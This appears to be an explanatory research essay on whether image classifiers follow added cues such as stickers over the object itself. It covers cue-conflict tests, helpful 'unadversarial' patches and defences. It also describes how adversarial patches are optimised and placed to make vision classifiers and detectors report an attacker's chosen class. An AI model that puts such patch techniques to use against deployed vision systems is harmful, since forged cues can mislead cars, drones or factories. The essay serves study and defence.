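# When an Image Classifier Follows an Added Cue Instead of the Object

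## What it means for a classifier to ignore the object, and how this is tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, truck or ship. In some uses, the people who build the system can also control some of what the camera sees. A drone operator can repaint the landing pad, and a road authority can redesign its signs. One way to raise accuracy is therefore to add a sticker, border or printed texture to the scene instead of changing the program. A *cue* is anything in the image, other than the object itself, that can indicate a class. A *boosting signal* is a cue added on purpose to make correct classification more likely. The *object content* is the pixels that show the thing the label refers to.

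The worry is that the classifier will rely on the cue alone. To define this precisely and test for it, we need some detail about how a classifier works.

### From pixels to a prediction

A digital image is a grid of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. A classifier for it therefore takes in 3,072 numbers and outputs ten class scores (Johnson, 2022, *Lecture 3*). The simplest kind computes each score as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

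Stanford CS231n's *Lecture 2* (2025) works through this calculation for a four-pixel image with values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat weights are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, and the cat constant is 1.1, so the cat score is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. For the same pixels, the dog weights give a score of about 438 and the ship weights about 61. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score, which here is dog.

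Modern classifiers stack many layers of such sums, with a simple nonlinear step between layers. Most then convert the final scores into percentages that add up to 100 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. A "confident" prediction is one with a high percentage. Pixels from the cat and pixels from the sticker go into the same sums, with nothing to mark which are which.

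Training sets the classifier's weights. The training program runs a few labelled images through the classifier and computes how wrong the scores are. It then works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves every weight a small step that way. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this with the next few images, many thousands of times. In *Deep learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare this method, called gradient descent, to walking downhill in a hilly landscape, where the height at each point is the error for one setting of the weights.

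Training adjusts a classifier's weights only to match the labels. If every ship photograph in the training set has a green border, weights that respond to green borders reduce the error just as well as weights that respond to hulls, and they may do so sooner.

### Shortcuts, and why accuracy does not reveal them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. A shortcut based on an added cue works only while the cue still predicts the label.

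Their toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the experimenters broke the link between position and class, because it had learned positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on pictures from the same source can't show which rule a network learned. The same authors retell a case from animal research in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was odd because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for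 smell.

A classifier can be highly accurate without a recognisable object in the image. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* reports that classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 images with 95% of their pixels missing lost very little test accuracy. The same was true on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, when 90% of the pixels were missing.

Suppose a designer gives each class of object its own sticker (a *class-specific* cue) and accuracy climbs from 80% to 98%. The classifier may still rely mostly on the object and use the sticker only to settle doubtful cases, or it may now respond only to the sticker. The accuracy figure is consistent with both. In *Unadversarial Examples* (2021), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues designed stickers to help existing classifiers and wanted to avoid the second outcome. They intended a sticker to support the signal from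 the image without making the model disregard the image altogether.

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) overlaid textures on CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a final scoring layer on top of a fixed vision network. They trained one classifier on images whose texture matched the object's class half the time, and another on degraded images whose texture always matched. On test images that resembled the training images, the first classifier scored 89.4% and the second 89.1%. When the texture belonged to a different class from the object, the first gave the object's class for 72.5% of images and the second for 3.7%.

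### Four kinds of test image

Exposing the difference takes images that break the link between cue and object. Park and colleagues use four test views, and the same four serve for any added cue:

- Cue and object agree, for example a cat with the cat sticker.
- Cue and object conflict, for example a cat with the truck sticker.
- The tester removes the cue and leaves the object.
- The tester removes the object and leaves the cue.

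(Their own version of the first view keeps whatever correlation the training images had, so when the texture was only sometimes right in training it is only sometimes right in that view too.)

The second view is the *conflict test*, which yields two numbers. Let *y* be the object's class, *t* the cue's class and *f*(*x*) the classifier's prediction for image *x*. *Conflict accuracy* is the share of conflict images for which *f*(*x*) = *y*, and the *cue-choice rate* is the share for which *f*(*x*) = *t*. The two need not add up to 100%, since the classifier can predict a third class. When Salman and colleagues tested images in which the sticker and photograph conflicted, the classifier predicted the photograph's class 60.3% of the time, the sticker's class 31.2% of the time and another class the remaining 8.5%.

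That remainder can be much larger. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known conflict test, which used 1,280 hybrid images that combine the shape of one class with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The test compared people with convolutional networks (CNNs), the long-standard design for image classifiers, which applies small pattern detectors across the whole picture. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, chose it 22.1% of the time. These percentages exclude every answer that matched neither cue. The researchers also warn that many of the hybrids were hard to recognise.

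Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined these hybrids, counting answers across the full list of labels. On average, CNNs trained on ImageNet assigned the shape class 4% of the time, the texture class 21% of the time, and some other class about three-quarters of the time. When the scoring considered only a preselected set of classes, the figures rose to 20% for shape and 30% for texture, because the classifier's second- or third-ranked label then counted as its answer.

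Kim and colleagues also object to reducing the two rates to a ratio. A model that chooses the shape label for 8% of images and the texture label for 2% has the same ratio as one that does so for 80% and 20%, though the first hardly recognises anything. So both rates belong in any report of a conflict test, measured over all the labels the classifier can use.

A conflict result also holds only for the cue size tested. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment on the same hybrids, whose texture fills the background as well as the object. The experimenters made the background white, then gradually restored it. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the amount of background restored. A classifier that follows the object over a sticker of one size could well follow the sticker at three times that size.

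### Overridden or ignored

When a classifier follows an added cue that conflicts with the object, it may be ignoring the object or only giving it less weight than the cue. Suppose that in one ten-class classifier, a sticker adds 6 points to the score of the class it stands for, the pixels of a cat add 4 points to the cat score, and all other scores stay at 0. A second classifier responds to stickers in the same way, but the pixels of the cat add nothing.

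| Test view | Image | Object adds 4 (overridden) | Object adds 0 (ignored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Cat, cat sticker | Cat 10; answer: cat | Cat 6; answer: cat |
| Conflict | Cat, truck sticker | Cat 4, truck 6; answer: truck | Cat 0, truck 6; answer: truck |
| Cue removed | Cat, no sticker | Cat 4; answer: cat | All 0; a guess |
| Object removed | Truck sticker on a blank background | Truck 6; answer: truck | Truck 6; answer: truck |

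In the first classifier, the object content is *overridden*, meaning that it still affects the scores but the cue outweighs it. In the second, it is *ignored*, so replacing the cat with a ship while leaving the sticker on doesn't change the output. Both classifiers have a conflict accuracy of zero and a cue-choice rate of 100%, so the conflict test alone can't distinguish them. The view with the cue removed can, because the first classifier is correct on it while the second performs at chance.

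If a tester has access to the percentages, they can also help show whether a classifier is ignoring the object. On the conflict image, the first classifier assigns 87% to truck and 12% to cat, while the second assigns 98% to truck and no more to cat than to any other remaining class.

Real networks don't necessarily add points this simply. One could ignore the object completely whenever a sticker is present, but still pass the cue-removed test because it uses the object when there is no sticker. Detecting this requires another test, in which the cue stays fixed and the object is changed to see whether the scores change.

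The point matters most for a *fixed model*, a classifier whose training ended before anyone designed the cue. Because it learned without the cue, it is almost guaranteed to pass the cue-removed test. Conflict accuracy well above chance is direct evidence that the object still influences the model's prediction when the sticker is present.

It can be hard to tell from a single image whether a classifier ignored the object, as the elephant-skinned cat shows. When ResNet-50 was shown only the elephant skin, it assigned 81.4% to Indian elephant. When it was shown the hybrid, it assigned 63.9% to Indian elephant, followed by a lemur and a black swan, with no cat in the top three. The cat's outline might have caused the change, or it might be a side effect of the image processing.

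Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, think conflict tests are the wrong way to measure dependence. They argue that a conspicuous cue can determine the model's answer in a conflict test even if the model doesn't need that cue to classify ordinary images. So they removed information from images and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed out texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. They concluded that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

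Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, accept the distinction between winning a conflict and mattering for ordinary recognition, but not the conclusion. They argue that shuffling squares may do more damage to an image than smoothing does. Using a fixed set of hand-built image measurements, they estimated how much harder each manipulation made it to separate the classes. They then compared blur, which suppresses texture, with geometric distortion, which suppresses shape, at equal levels of estimated damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy to blur, which points to texture. The finding depends on their choice of measurements and manipulations, as they acknowledge, but the objection seems right because a drop in accuracy after a feature is removed reflects both the model's dependence on that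 feature and the damage done to the picture.

This problem mostly doesn't arise when a tester removes an added cue, such as a sticker, because leaving it off keeps the object intact. A classifier that has only seen images with borders might still make errors on a borderless image because it looks unfamiliar. Removing the object is harder. CIFAR-10 doesn't include outlines of its objects, so Park and colleagues used a blurred, low-contrast version of the photograph, mixed at 10% with 90% texture. Their object-removed results are therefore approximate.

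### When the cue is forged, misplaced or missing

Outside the laboratory, a cue can fail to match the object for several reasons. For example, someone may forge the cue. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes printed stickers that work in any scene and cause classifiers to ignore the other items in view and report a class the attacker chose. A genuine cue can also end up on the wrong object, as when a factory worker puts the sticker for one part on another. In both cases the classifier receives a conflict image, and the cue-choice rate estimates how often it will report the cue's class instead of the object's. The rate is probably an underestimate for forgeries, because an attacker can design a stronger sticker than the one the tester used. The classifier may also give the wrong class a high percentage, as in the invented example, so a safeguard that refers only doubtful cases to a person would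 miss the error.

A cue can also get dirty, hidden or lost, as when snow covers a landing pad or a sticker peels off. Salman and colleagues note that a system built around QR codes fails entirely when something hides or removes the code, whereas a fixed model can still recognise the object unaided. Before relying on any boosting signal where this can happen, users should check the model's accuracy with the cue removed. A half-covered cue needs its own test, because it could resemble the cue for another class and do more harm than no cue.

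## Unadversarial patches, designed to help a finished classifier

An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. This is possible because small, well-chosen changes to the pixels can greatly change a classifier's scores. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct class, δ a change to the image and *L* the classifier's error. An attacker chooses δ to make *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) as large as possible. Salman and colleagues used the same sensitivity to help the classifier, choosing δ to make the error as small as possible. They called the result an *unadversarial example*.

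In practice, a designer controls one surface in a scene that also contains weather, shadows and background, so the researchers changed only a square sticker, which they call a patch, or the paint on a three-dimensional object. A designer who controlled every pixel would not need a patch or special paint, because the label could go directly into the image.

### Optimising the patch

The method starts from a classifier that someone has already trained. To make a patch for the class "tiger", the program does the following:

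1. It fills a small square with random colours.
2. It takes a training photograph of a tiger and pastes the square onto it at a random place, size and angle.
3. It runs the result through the classifier and computes the error for the label "tiger".
4. It works out how the error would change with each colour value in the square, and shifts every value a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The classifier's weights stay as they were.
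5. It repeats this with more tiger photographs until the error stops falling or a set number of rounds has passed.

Step 4 applies the gradient descent of ordinary training to the patch's pixels instead of the classifier's weights. Each colour value *p* becomes *p* − η·sign(∂*L*/∂*p*), so every value moves up or down by the same amount, η. The patch is specific to one class, so in principle the classifier could get the label from the patch alone, without using the tiger.

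Salman and colleagues placed the patches at random partly because most classification datasets don't record where the object is in the picture. They would have preferred to put each patch on the object itself. With random placement, a patch may land beside the tiger in one photograph and across its face in another.

### How much the patches helped

On ImageNet, a patch covering about 5% of the picture raised accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. (Salman and colleagues call the classifier a ResNet-50 in one place and the smaller ResNet-18 in another. The smaller one seems likelier, since a standard ResNet-50 already gets about 76% of ImageNet right and so has less than 26.3 points to gain.)

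They then damaged the patched pictures in 15 ways, including blur, noise, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The damage affected the patch as well as the rest of the picture, and nothing like it had been applied during optimisation. The 5% patch still raised accuracy by 31.7 points on average.

To test whether the effect still held in real photographs, the researchers printed four patches on an inkjet printer and taped them to household objects. They photographed each object with a phone from 18 positions, once with the patch and once without. The classifier was an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet.

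| Object | Correct without patch | Correct with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Toy racing car | 22% (4 of 18) | 83% (15 of 18) |
| Eggnog container | 22% (4 of 18) | 44% (8 of 18) |
| Coffee pot | 39% (7 of 18) | 56% (10 of 18) |
| Toy warplane | 67% (12 of 18) | 83% (15 of 18) |

All four improved, but the warplane's gain was only three photographs. Salman and colleagues' post on Microsoft's research site gives different figures: 46% and 96% for the car, and 67% and 78% for the plane. Neither 46% nor 96% is a possible score out of 18, so the car's figures presumably come from another set of photographs. The patches seem to help, but the size of the gain for any one object is much less certain.

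The researchers placed a painted jet, bus, container ship and truck in a simulated city and viewed them from a thousand camera positions at each of five locations. The optimised paint generally worked better than the normal paint and helped most in bad weather, though the container ship's normal paint did slightly better in light fog and dust.

They also optimised the surface of a landing pad for a simulated drone, whose vision model estimates the pad's position instead of naming a class. In clear air, the drone landed correctly every time on either pad. In fog, it landed correctly every time on the optimised pad and 60% of the time on the standard one. In denser fog, it landed correctly more than 70% of the time on the optimised pad and failed on the standard one.

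### When patch and photograph disagree

None of these results shows whether the classifier still used the object, because the patch always matched the object's class. The first version of the paper, from December 2020, did not test this. The 2021 NeurIPS version added a conflict test, in which Salman and colleagues put patches for the wrong class on CIFAR-10 photographs and had a ResNet-50 classify the photographs.

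With the right patch, the classifier was correct on 98.93% of images. With a wrong patch, its conflict accuracy was 60.3% and its cue-choice rate was 31.2%, so it followed the photograph about twice as often as the patch. The 60.3% accuracy is well above the 10% expected by chance in a ten-class test, which supports the researchers' claim that the model does not ignore the image, at least for this model and these patches.

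Swapping the right patch for a wrong one lowered accuracy by nearly 39 points, and in most of the errors the classifier chose the patch's class. That class received 31.2% of the answers, while the eight classes that matched neither the photograph nor the patch received 8.5% in total, about 1% each. If the CIFAR-10 figures carried over to a factory where workers sometimes mix up the stickers, nearly a third of the mislabelled parts would go into the bin that matches the wrong sticker.

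For that 31.2%, the test can't show whether the network ignored the object or the patch overrode it. An override seems more likely, because the same network with the same kind of patch followed the object in most images. The patch presumably determined the answer where the object was already hard to recognise. The percentages the network assigned to each class would help to settle this, but the published result reports only the winning class.

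The result seems surprising because the stickers in *Adversarial Patch*, which are made by a similar kind of optimisation, cause a classifier to report the attacker's class almost regardless of what else is in view. Salman and colleagues attribute the difference to the images used for optimisation. An attacker optimises a patch on images of all kinds, whereas they optimised each patch only on images of its own class, so their cat patch, for example, was never optimised to override a truck.

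As an invented example, suppose a ten-class classifier computes each class's score by adding the contributions of the object and the patch. A cat's pixels add 4 points to the cat score, and a truck's pixels add 4 points to the truck score. On a cat photograph, a cat patch worth 3 points is enough for the classifier to give "cat" a probability of 99%. On a truck photograph with the same patch, the truck score is still higher, at 4 points to 3. The patch would have to be worth almost 9 points to bring "cat" to 99% on the truck photograph.

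This account is plausible, but own-class optimisation only removes the pressure to make a dominant patch, and one can still result. A patch worth 9 points would give an even lower error on cat photographs than a patch worth 3, and the procedure doesn't penalise the excess. That may be why the cue-choice rate was as high as 31.2%. Salman and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly. A direct test would be to optimise two cat patches of the same size, one on cats alone and the other on all ten classes, and run both through the same conflict test.

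### What the conflict test leaves out

The test covers only CIFAR-10, but the main gains were on ImageNet. CIFAR-10's ten classes are mostly easy to tell apart, whereas ImageNet has a thousand, including many similar breeds of dog. The correct ImageNet class therefore often scores only slightly higher than the next one, and a weak patch could change the prediction. But a patch for the wrong ImageNet class would usually represent something quite unlike the object, which might make the classifier less likely to follow it. It's hard to predict which effect would be larger.

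A more serious gap is that Salman and colleagues report the conflict result for only one patch size and don't say which. Their other CIFAR-10 experiments used patches from 3 to 20 pixels wide, or about 1% to 39% of the picture. The CIFAR-10 example in their released code uses a ResNet-50 and a patch 10 pixels wide, about 10% of the picture, so that may be the size behind the 60.3%.

The researchers tried ImageNet patches covering 1%, 5%, 20% and 45% of the picture, and accuracy rose at every step. A square that covers 45% of a picture is about two-thirds as wide as the picture, so if it lies upright and wholly inside the frame, it always covers the centre, where the object usually is. Since accuracy still rose, the patch must have supplied more useful evidence than it hid.

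The rise in accuracy doesn't establish whether the classifier was by then relying only on the patch or still using the object too. The visible parts of the object and its surroundings were still adding to the right class's score, and the total would rise either way. Conflict accuracy would very probably fall as the patch grew, since a larger patch adds more to its own class's score and hides more of the object. A conflict test at each of the four sizes would show the size at which the patch outweighs the object, which would be more useful than the single average to anyone choosing a sticker.

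Another problem is that a patch covers part of the picture as well as adding evidence for its class. The conflict test lacks the usual control for this, a neutral patch of the same size, such as a plain grey square. The distribution of the errors partly makes up for the missing control. If covering the object were the only cause, the wrong answers should not concentrate on the patch's class, yet that class received nearly 30 times as many as the average of the other eight. Covering the object could still have contributed to these errors by lowering the score of the correct class.

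The test also includes no images of the patch without the object. Pasting the tiger patch onto an empty background would show whether the patch alone makes the classifier answer "tiger" or only strengthens tiger-like evidence already in the image. The second result would fit the researchers' hope that a patch merely assists the classifier, and would make a misplaced patch less worrying.

### When the patch is missing

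Salman and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the *fixed-model* setting, the designer of the object can't change the classifier, as when a road engineer designs signs for cars that other companies have programmed. In the *free-model* setting, the same people control both, as they might in a factory, so they can train the classifier and design the stickers together. All of Salman and colleagues' optimised patches belong to the fixed-model setting. Any method that works in that setting also works in the free-model one, but the reverse isn't true.

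Designing a patch for a fixed classifier leaves the weights unchanged, so the classifier's output on unpatched pictures stays exactly the same. If the patch is missing, only the gain it provided is lost, whereas a QR-code reader can't identify an object at all without its code. Such a reader would also fail every conflict test, because it doesn't use the object's appearance.

The guarantee that the classifier still works without the patch can mean very little, because people add patches in the conditions where the classifier does badly alone. Without its sticker, the toy racing car goes back to 22%, and the drone in dense fog goes back to failing. An operator who starts flying in fog because the new pad makes it possible has come to depend on the pad, even though the vision model has not changed. The guarantee also covers only a missing patch, not a wrong one.

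To compare the optimised patches with QR codes, the researchers pasted a code for the correct class onto each ImageNet picture, damaged the pictures as before and ran standard code-reading software. The software did far worse than the classifier with optimised patches. The comparison covers only ImageNet because CIFAR-10 pictures are too small for a readable code.

One of their baselines did train a new classifier. They gave each class a fixed square of random noise and pasted it onto that class's training pictures. The classifier could learn a shortcut, because the noise alone was enough to identify the label during training. On damaged pictures, these classifiers did consistently worse than unchanged classifiers with optimised patches, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

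One possible reason is that the new classifiers had come to rely on the noise squares, which blur and static easily spoil. Another is that random noise is a poorer signal than a pattern optimised for the network. Salman and colleagues didn't test these classifiers with the squares removed or swapped, so we can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right. It does show that training a classifier together with its cue isn't always an improvement. The researchers left optimising the classifier and patch together for future work.

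### Assistive signals and angelic patches

At about the same time, Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed nearly the same idea in *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers*. They define an *assistive signal* as a change to an image that raises the classifier's confidence in an answer it already gets right. They too optimised each patch only on images of its own class. Salman and colleagues offered this choice as an explanation after seeing their conflict result, but Pestana and colleagues made it deliberately, so that a patch would have little or no effect on other classes and nobody could turn it into an attack. They report no test of whether this worked. The 2021 conflict test suggests that the precaution helps, but not enough to make the effect on other classes that small.

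Their paper shows why a neutral control matters. They put a plain black patch on computer-generated pictures of a car and showed them to several classifiers. The classifiers' confidence changed, and some gave labels unrelated to vehicles. So even a patch without any designed cue can cause errors, just by covering something or looking out of place.

Most of their work concerns patches that must work from different viewpoints. They compared patches optimised on flat photographs with patches optimised on many rendered views of a three-dimensional object under varying light. One classifier, DenseNet121, misclassified a traffic sign from all three test views, both without a patch and with the flat-photograph patch. With the patch optimised on rendered views, it classified the sign correctly from all three, with confidence between 70% and 83%.

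They also optimised the whole surface of a car. The resulting paint included recognisable car parts that the plain model lacked, such as door details, and it replaced a jeep's round headlights with rectangular ones like those of other jeeps. A classifier that follows this added pattern is therefore partly following the object too. This does no harm on a car, but the same pattern painted on a boat would be strong evidence for the wrong answer.

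Pestana and colleagues write that their signals transfer well to other classifiers, but their results are mixed. With a full car texture optimised for the network VGG16, DenseNet121 classified the car correctly from all three views. VGG16 got all three views wrong when the texture was optimised for DenseNet121. For textures that left out the windows, lights and tyres, stronger optimisation made the transfer worse.

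Si, Li and colleagues (2023) aimed mainly for transfer in *Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance*. Their example is a pedestrian who wears a patterned raincoat so that every company's self-driving cars will notice them. They designed the patches for an *object detector*, which draws a box around each object it finds and names the object. They optimised each patch to improve both the box and the name, and placed it at the centre of every object of its class, where it covered at most a quarter of the box.

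On street and household photographs with simulated frost, patches optimised with frost raised the average precision of a detector called Faster R-CNN from 14.0 to 22.0. Average precision is a standard measure of how well a detector finds objects and how accurately it boxes them. Patches optimised without frost gave a smaller gain, from 14.3 to 17.8. The researchers also printed patches and filmed cups, people, bottles and laptops in four places. With frost added to the footage, the patches raised the share of objects detected by about 30 points on average. Without frost, there was often little room for improvement, and in one scene the patch lowered the detection of cups from 100% to 89.5%.

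A patch optimised on one detector helped a second detector with only some kinds of object. Patches optimised by alternating between two detectors also helped three detectors that were not used in the optimisation. This transfer is good for pedestrians, but a patch on the wrong object would probably also mislead cars from many companies.

Si and colleagues found that the patches still helped when only some of the objects had one, and when the patch was away from the object's centre. They didn't test a patch on an object of another class, such as the bottle patch on a cup. A conflict test for a detector would need slightly different scoring, because the detector can report both a cup and a bottle in the same place, or neither. Conflict accuracy and the cue-choice rate could then add up to more than 100%.

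In a scene with several people, a patch on one person might also affect how well a detector finds somebody standing nearby, a problem that doesn't arise for a classifier with one object per picture. Si and colleagues found no average loss of performance on other objects in the scene, but they want tests in more realistic scenes before anyone assumes that the detector still detects pedestrians without patches as well as before.

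## Adversarial patches, designed to win on any image

In a demonstration from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), the widely used image network VGG16 classifies a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. Adding a small printed sticker to the table changes the answer to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Salman and colleagues' helpful patches are nearly the same kind of object, but in their conflict test the classifier's answer matched the photograph 60.3% of the time and the patch 31.2% of the time.

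### The two objectives

Both kinds of patch come from maximising an average. Let *p* be the patch, *x* a photograph, *l* the patch's position and *t* its size and angle, and let *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*) be the photograph with the patch pasted on. The attacker wants the classifier to report a class *ŷ*, and looks for the *p* that maximises

E[log Pr(*ŷ* | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*))], with *x* drawn from **all** photographs.

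Pr is the probability the classifier gives to *ŷ*, and E is the average over photographs, positions, sizes and angles. The designer of a helpful patch maximises

E[log Pr(*ŷ* | *A*(*p*, *x*, *l*, *t*))], with *x* drawn only from photographs **of class *ŷ***.

Only about one ImageNet photograph in a thousand shows a toaster, so almost all the images in the attacker's average are conflict images. The attacker is in effect optimising the patch to win a conflict test. The average is taken over the logarithm of the probability of "toaster", which is −0.01 at 99% and −4.6 at 1%, so photographs still classified by their object lower it most.

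In the invented classifier from the previous section, an object is worth 4 points. Suppose a designer strengthens the cat patch from 3 points to 9. On cat photographs, the error (minus the logarithm of the probability of "cat") falls from 0.008 to almost zero. On truck photographs it falls from 1.41 to 0.008, an improvement about 170 times as large. If the designer optimises the patch on cat photographs alone, the extra strength therefore barely reduces the error.

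The best available figure for comparison on CIFAR-10 comes from *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Its "dog" patch, designed to work on any image, cut a network's accuracy from 94.1% to 28.1%, whereas Salman and colleagues' wrong-class patches left accuracy at 60.3%. The gap fits the explanation based on the patches' objectives, but the networks differed and the patch sizes may have too.

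### How large the patch has to be

The 2017 experimenters tested each patch size on 400 random photographs, with the patch at a random position, and plotted the results. According to the summary of these results in *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), when the attacker had access to the network, a patch covering about 10% of the picture worked in about 90% of the tested conditions. A disguised patch had to cover about 35% for a similar result.

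A patch also had to be larger to work on a network that the attacker hadn't used to optimise it. It had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the view.

As a control, the experimenters pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective than the optimised patch at making the networks classify the image as a toaster.

### Patches that leave the object uncovered

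A patch that covers 10% of a picture at a random position will often hide part of the object, which could make the classifier much easier to fool.

Karmon and colleagues used patches covering 2% of the picture and placed them in a corner, where they were least likely to touch the main object. They made patches for 14 classes and tried each on 100 new photographs. The network, Inception v3, ranked the patch's class first in 74.1% of cases and gave it at least 90% confidence in 28.3%. These patches could be smaller than the 2017 ones partly because they didn't have to work when printed or at different sizes and angles.

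In *Adversarial Patches Exploiting Contextual Reasoning in Object Detection* (2019), Saha, Subramanya and colleagues were stricter about overlap. They tried to make the detector YOLOv2 miss every object of one class, and they discarded any picture in which such an object touched the patch area. Their patch, which covered less than 6% of the picture in the top left corner, lowered mean average precision over 20 classes from 76.9 to 56.2. The drop varied greatly by class, with aeroplanes falling from 79.3 to 29.7 and dining tables hardly changing. In a related experiment, a white square or random noise in the same place did no harm.

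Saha and colleagues blame the detector's use of context. YOLOv2 processes the whole picture at once, so pixels far from a car can affect the score for "car". When they rebuilt the later layers so that each output depended on a smaller area, the patch had no effect, but precision on ordinary pictures fell to 59.6. Penalising influence from outside an object's box during training worked better, keeping precision at 76.1 on ordinary pictures and raising it to 64.8 on attacked ones. Their experiments rule out occlusion as the cause, but most of them test patches meant to hide one class rather than produce another.

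### How a small region comes to dominate

*Adversarial Patch* attributes the effect to salience. A training photograph may contain several things but has only one label, so the network has to learn to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. This explanation is plausible, but it leaves open what makes a patch salient inside the network.

Yu and colleagues explain this more specifically for convolutional networks. The last stage of ResNet-50 represents the picture as a 7 by 7 grid of regions, each described by a list of numbers called a *feature vector*. The network averages the 49 vectors and computes the class scores from the result. Nothing limits how large any one vector can be, so a few large vectors can dominate the average. Suppose 40 regions each contribute 1 unit to "banana", while the nine around a patch each contribute 5 units to "toaster".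 "Toaster" wins by 45 to 40, even though about four-fifths of the grid supports "banana".

They found this pattern in ResNet-50 with patches covering 5% of the picture. They estimate that a winning patch has to change the vectors at its centre by at least 2.2 times the average vector length in the unpatched picture. The change exceeded this threshold in 99.2% of the images they tested. The change also grew with depth, from about 1.05 times the average in an early stage to 3.39 times in the last.

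Large activations could be a side effect of the attack, so the experiment that limits them is more informative. Throughout the network, Yu and colleagues shortened any vector longer than 1.1 times the average length at that stage. Accuracy on patched ImageNet pictures rose from 0.3% to 59.6%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 76.1% to 73.3%. They optimised new patches against the altered network, so the gain doesn't come merely from testing patches made for a different network.

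Karmon and colleagues doubt that the patch is especially salient to the network. They computed which pixel changes would restore the original answer, and the area that needed the most change overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases. For a sports car that the network had classified as an iPod with 98% confidence, the changes strengthened the front of the car and barely altered the patch. This doesn't necessarily contradict the large-activation account, because their method measures the effect of small changes, and a very strong signal can remain strong after one. Deleting the patch might still have restored the car classification.

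### Ignored or overridden

The toaster result doesn't show that the network ignored the banana, though *Adversarial Patch* describes it that way. With a single rival, a class reaches 99% probability when its score is about 4.6 points higher, however high the rival's score is. The network could therefore score "banana" as high as it did without the patch and still classify the image as a toaster.

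A better test is to keep the patch and change the photograph. In Karmon and colleagues' results, with the patch for "baseball" added, the network gave that class an average probability of 98% on photographs of bananas, 80% on brown bears, 50% on hatchets and 18% on academic gowns. If the network had ignored everything but the patch, these figures would have been about the same. There were only 100 test photographs, so each average comes from very few images, but the differences are large. The rest of the picture evidently still affected the result, so the patch was overriding that evidence rather than making the network ignore it.

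The clipping experiment is also evidence that the patch overrides the object's features rather than removing them. Once no region could contribute much more than the average, the network identified the object in most pictures, so the object's features must have survived in the altered network. One failure was a photograph of chocolate sauce. Yu and colleagues suggest that the sauce had too little visible texture to produce strong features, so even the weakened patch could outweigh it. Such a failure is expected if the patch and object compete on strength. Average accuracy can't rule out that the object's contribution still fell to nothing in some pictures.

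### Newer vision models

The results so far mostly concern convolutional networks from 2017 or earlier. Many newer models are *vision transformers*, which cut the picture into squares and turn each square into a vector called a token. Each layer then updates every token with information from all the others, in proportions that the network computes from the picture.

Transformers without a defence remain vulnerable. *STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested patches of 40 by 40 pixels, about 3% of the picture. ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.5% to 3.6% for the transformer ViT-B/16, and from 83.8% to 7.2% for a classifier built on the newer DINOv2. With patches of 50 by 50 pixels, ViT-B/16's accuracy was 1.2%. Altering the few tokens with the most unusual statistics restored the two models' accuracy to 78.8% and 83.9% on the smaller patch. This is much like removing the patch,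 so the recovery shows that the patch hadn't hidden the object, but not whether the object influenced the prediction while the patch was there. The exact figures may be unreliable, because one table contains an accuracy of 100.3% and another repeats results listed under a different attack.

A patch's success can depend heavily on its position. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) placed a 32-by-32-pixel patch on the part of the picture that mattered most to a separate network. ViT-B/16 assigned the picture to the attacker's chosen class 98.4% of the time, compared with 2.7% when the patch was at a random position. With a 64-by-64-pixel patch, random placement succeeded 87.9% of the time on ViT-B/16 but only 19.6% on another transformer, Swin-B/16. The researchers had optimised the patches for the important area, where the patches probably also covered part of the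 object.

Corner patches can reduce accuracy even in a transformer built to resist them. In *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025), such a model classified 79.8% of pictures correctly without patches, but only 46.3% with four corner patches that each covered 1% of the picture. *Vision Transformers* (Cools, Maathuis and colleagues, 2025) reports that patches made a DINOv3 classifier miss 65% of the people it should have found. This result is harder to interpret because the patches covered 30% to 60% of the picture and there was no neutral patch for comparison.

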